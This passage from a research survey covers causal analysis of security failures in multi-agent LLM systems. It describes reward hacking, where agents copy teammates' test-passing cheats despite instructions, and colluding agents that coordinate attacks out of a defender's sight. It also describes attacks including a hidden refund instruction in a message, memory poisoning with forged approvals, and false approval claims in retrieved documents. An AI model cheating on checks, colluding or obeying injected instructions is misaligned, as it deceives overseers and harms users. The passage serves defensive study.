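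A defender could use the same measurement to find the stored facts that would do the most harm if wrong, and require confirmation before an agent changes them. The format of the memory also matters, since no alteration on the list increased the loss in the controls with the strictest format.

The attacker in this study rehearses on copies of an agent whose policy stays fixed, then makes one decision. Persistence therefore lengthens the causal chain but does not require a new kind of model. A game is needed once the defender audits the memory and the attacker chooses items that will pass the audit.

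### Re-running a trace with one step changed

Logs may not be enough to identify which stored item caused a failure. Zou and colleagues prove that if two alterations were equally likely beforehand, and the probability of any observation differs by at most *ε* between them, then any method using only the observations picks the wrong alteration at least (1 − *ε*)/2 of the time. With *ε* = 0.2, the error rate is at least 40%.

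Rerunning the agent can provide more evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a recorded run as a structural causal model in which each action depends on what the agent has read and done so far. The software restores the state before a chosen step and intervenes there. It can sample the agent's action again from the same policy, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. Because the agent may act differently each time, the software continues the run from that point many times and compares how often it ends badly.

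In Shah's example, a support agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to give a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose an agent reading this message decides on a refund half the time and always carries out its decision.

| Step redrawn | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 50% |
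| Deciding on the refund | 50% |
| Issuing the refund | 100% |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% |

Restarting a run at the order lookup also redraws the later decision, so the lookup appears to matter as much as the decision. Shah therefore assigns responsibility to the last step at which redrawing still changes the outcome, which here is the decision.

This rule fails when two steps cause a failure only together. Suppose a run ends badly only if both steps go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The chance of failure is 1 if the analyst keeps both original steps, 0.3 if she keeps one and 0.09 if she keeps neither. Judged separately, each step seems to add 0.7, for a total of 1.4, although the real difference is only 0.91. The *Shapley value* averages what a step adds over every order in which the analyst could restore the steps:

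½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

The two shares add up to 0.91. In a test with this total, Shah's software estimated the two shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and the share of a third step that played no part at about 0.

Shah validated the method only on artificial models with known answers, and its demonstrations use mock tools because real ones have side effects. For security analysis, the replay also has to start early enough to include the attacker's input. The agent decided to issue the refund, but the attacker acted through the message, so the analyst would have to replace the message as well as the decision. If the harm came from memory, the replay would have to start in the session that saved the item.

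Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add a control for successes that a second attempt would have produced anyway. They replace one action in a failed run, let the same agent continue five times, and measure how often it succeeds. They then subtract the success rate when the agent repeats its original action. The best of 13 models at choosing the replacement raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and 5 of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that an effective repair need not be at the original cause. A later step may be able to undo an earlier mistake.

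Many other methods have a person or a language model read the finished transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such a reader cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that accompanied it. Some methods do intervene, but do not always run the steps that follow. When *CausalFlow* (2026) cannot execute those steps, it predicts them, which reintroduces the errors of world models.

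### A compromise inside a team

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, followed attacks through a team of four agents. A Supervisor passes tasks along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieves documents, a Validator approves or rejects each task, and an Executor acts on a store of emails. The Executor's permission boundary requires a signed token that can be used only once and for one task. It also requires a separate check that a policy permits the action.

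In the first attack, called memory poisoning, a compromised routine takes the Validator's place and writes a forged approval into the agents' shared state. In the second, the Researcher retrieves a document containing the claim that somebody has already approved the task. The team received each of the 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times.

| Attack | Permission boundary | Unsafe tasks whose review the attack bypassed | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
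|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| False claim in a document | off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False claim in a document | on | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

Measuring only the final action would have hidden that the Validator was still compromised in the second row. The 100% bypass rate is unsurprising, however, because the compromised routine never calls the language model.

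Safin and colleagues then tested the two parts of the boundary separately, against an attacker who had the signing key. The token alone stopped nothing, since the attacker could sign his own approvals. The policy check alone stopped every unsafe action, because it tests whether an action is allowed regardless of who approved it. This test used a single run of the tasks, and its policy came from the same labels that graded the results. In the main tests, however, a policy written without access to the labels gave the same protection.

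The false claim never led to an unsafe action, but it caused the Validator to reject about half of the safe tasks, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the team's work would have largely succeeded. Adding an agent that removes claims of earlier approval reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4%. The Validator then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, and the boundary stopped them all. The false claims were conspicuous, so a subtler attacker might get more past both agents.

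### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

One agent can also corrupt another without anyone intending it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

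Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The teammate's cheat may not explain the whole difference, because a problem that encourages cheating would make both agents more likely to cheat. So in other experiments, Vaid wrote the record himself and changed one feature at a time. Adding one accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time.

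Copying also fell, from 96% to 68%, when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains working code that passes the test, so agents may be learning how to cheat as well as whether cheating is accepted.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Warnings were less effective after a cheat had been marked as accepted in the record. In a separate experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had that label, compared with 20% if it had no label.

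Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

These agents had the same instructions and weights whether or not they saw a cheat. Testing each agent alone would have missed most of the cheating, and so would using a causal graph without an arrow from the shared record to the agent's decision. The experiments had no attacker, but an outsider who could get one cheat accepted might not need to compromise any other agent.

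### Recovery and other gaps

Researchers have studied how compromise spreads much more than how to undo it, according to *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security. Removing the source does not repair the notes, credentials and new agents it has already affected. If three agents copy a false item into their notes, and three more agents copy it from each of those, deleting the original leaves twelve copies. In causal terms, recovery means finding everything downstream of the item and working out what it would have been without the item. Replaying events without the item could help restore stored files, but it cannot reverse a payment. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list quarantine and rollback for agents' memories among the open problems.

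Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on attacks that gradually redirect a team's goals or exhaust resources the agents share. They also examined 44 security evaluations, 42 of which kept the team's membership fixed, although real systems may create or admit agents while running. Of 21 evaluations that could have compared a team with a single agent, only six did. The other 15 show that an attack works on a team but, unlike Vaid's experiments on cheating, they don't show that the team made the problem worse.

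Twenty evaluations recorded full traces, but only one turned them into an explicit graph of which event depended on which. Yang and colleagues add that such a graph does not prove causation, and they recommend testing it by replay or by removing a component.

### What a causal game would need

A causal game of such a team needs a decision node for each agent at each step. The graph of variables cannot contain cycles, so the analyst has to draw a new copy of the memory for every step, with arrows from what agents wrote earlier to what they read later. One of Vaid's networks had 191 agents free to choose over four rounds after the first cheat, which would require 764 decision nodes. The agents' policies may still depend on one another in a cycle, and Hammond and colleagues note that this can produce several solutions.

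*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott et al., 2023) distinguishes a *forgetful* agent, which forgets an observation or the result of an earlier decision, from an *absent-minded* one, which cannot tell whether it has already decided. Language model agents that start new sessions with incomplete notes could be either. The same mathematics describes a team whose members share a goal but cannot communicate fully, so it also applies to collusion.

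In an example adapted from a coin game by Fox and colleagues, two colluding agents each choose one of two servers to attack, and the defender can guard only one. The attack works if both agents choose the same server and the defender guards the other. If the agents choose independently at random, they succeed at most a quarter of the time against a defender who responds well. Both could do better by choosing the server she guards less, but then she would guard that one. No equilibrium exists when they choose independently. If they share one coin toss beforehand, an equilibrium exists, and they succeed half the time. A defender who reads their messages during the attack would see no sign of the agreement.

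Finding such solutions is hard even for a computer. An agent that reads five yes-or-no entries from memory before making one yes-or-no decision has 2³² deterministic policies, or about 4.3 billion. Fox and colleagues prove that deciding whether an agent can exceed a given expected utility is complete for NP^PP, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Deciding whether independently randomising agents have an equilibrium is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always answer quickly. These are worst-case results. The problems are easier when there are few decisions and the graph resembles a tree, but a record that every agent reads and writes makes the graph much less like a tree.

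An analyst could shrink the game by keeping decision nodes only for the attacker and the defender and treating the other agents as chance nodes, with response rates taken from experiments such as Vaid's. But those rates may change with the defence. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included the statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and instructions without that statement. The analyst would therefore have to measure the rates again whenever the defender changed what the agents read.
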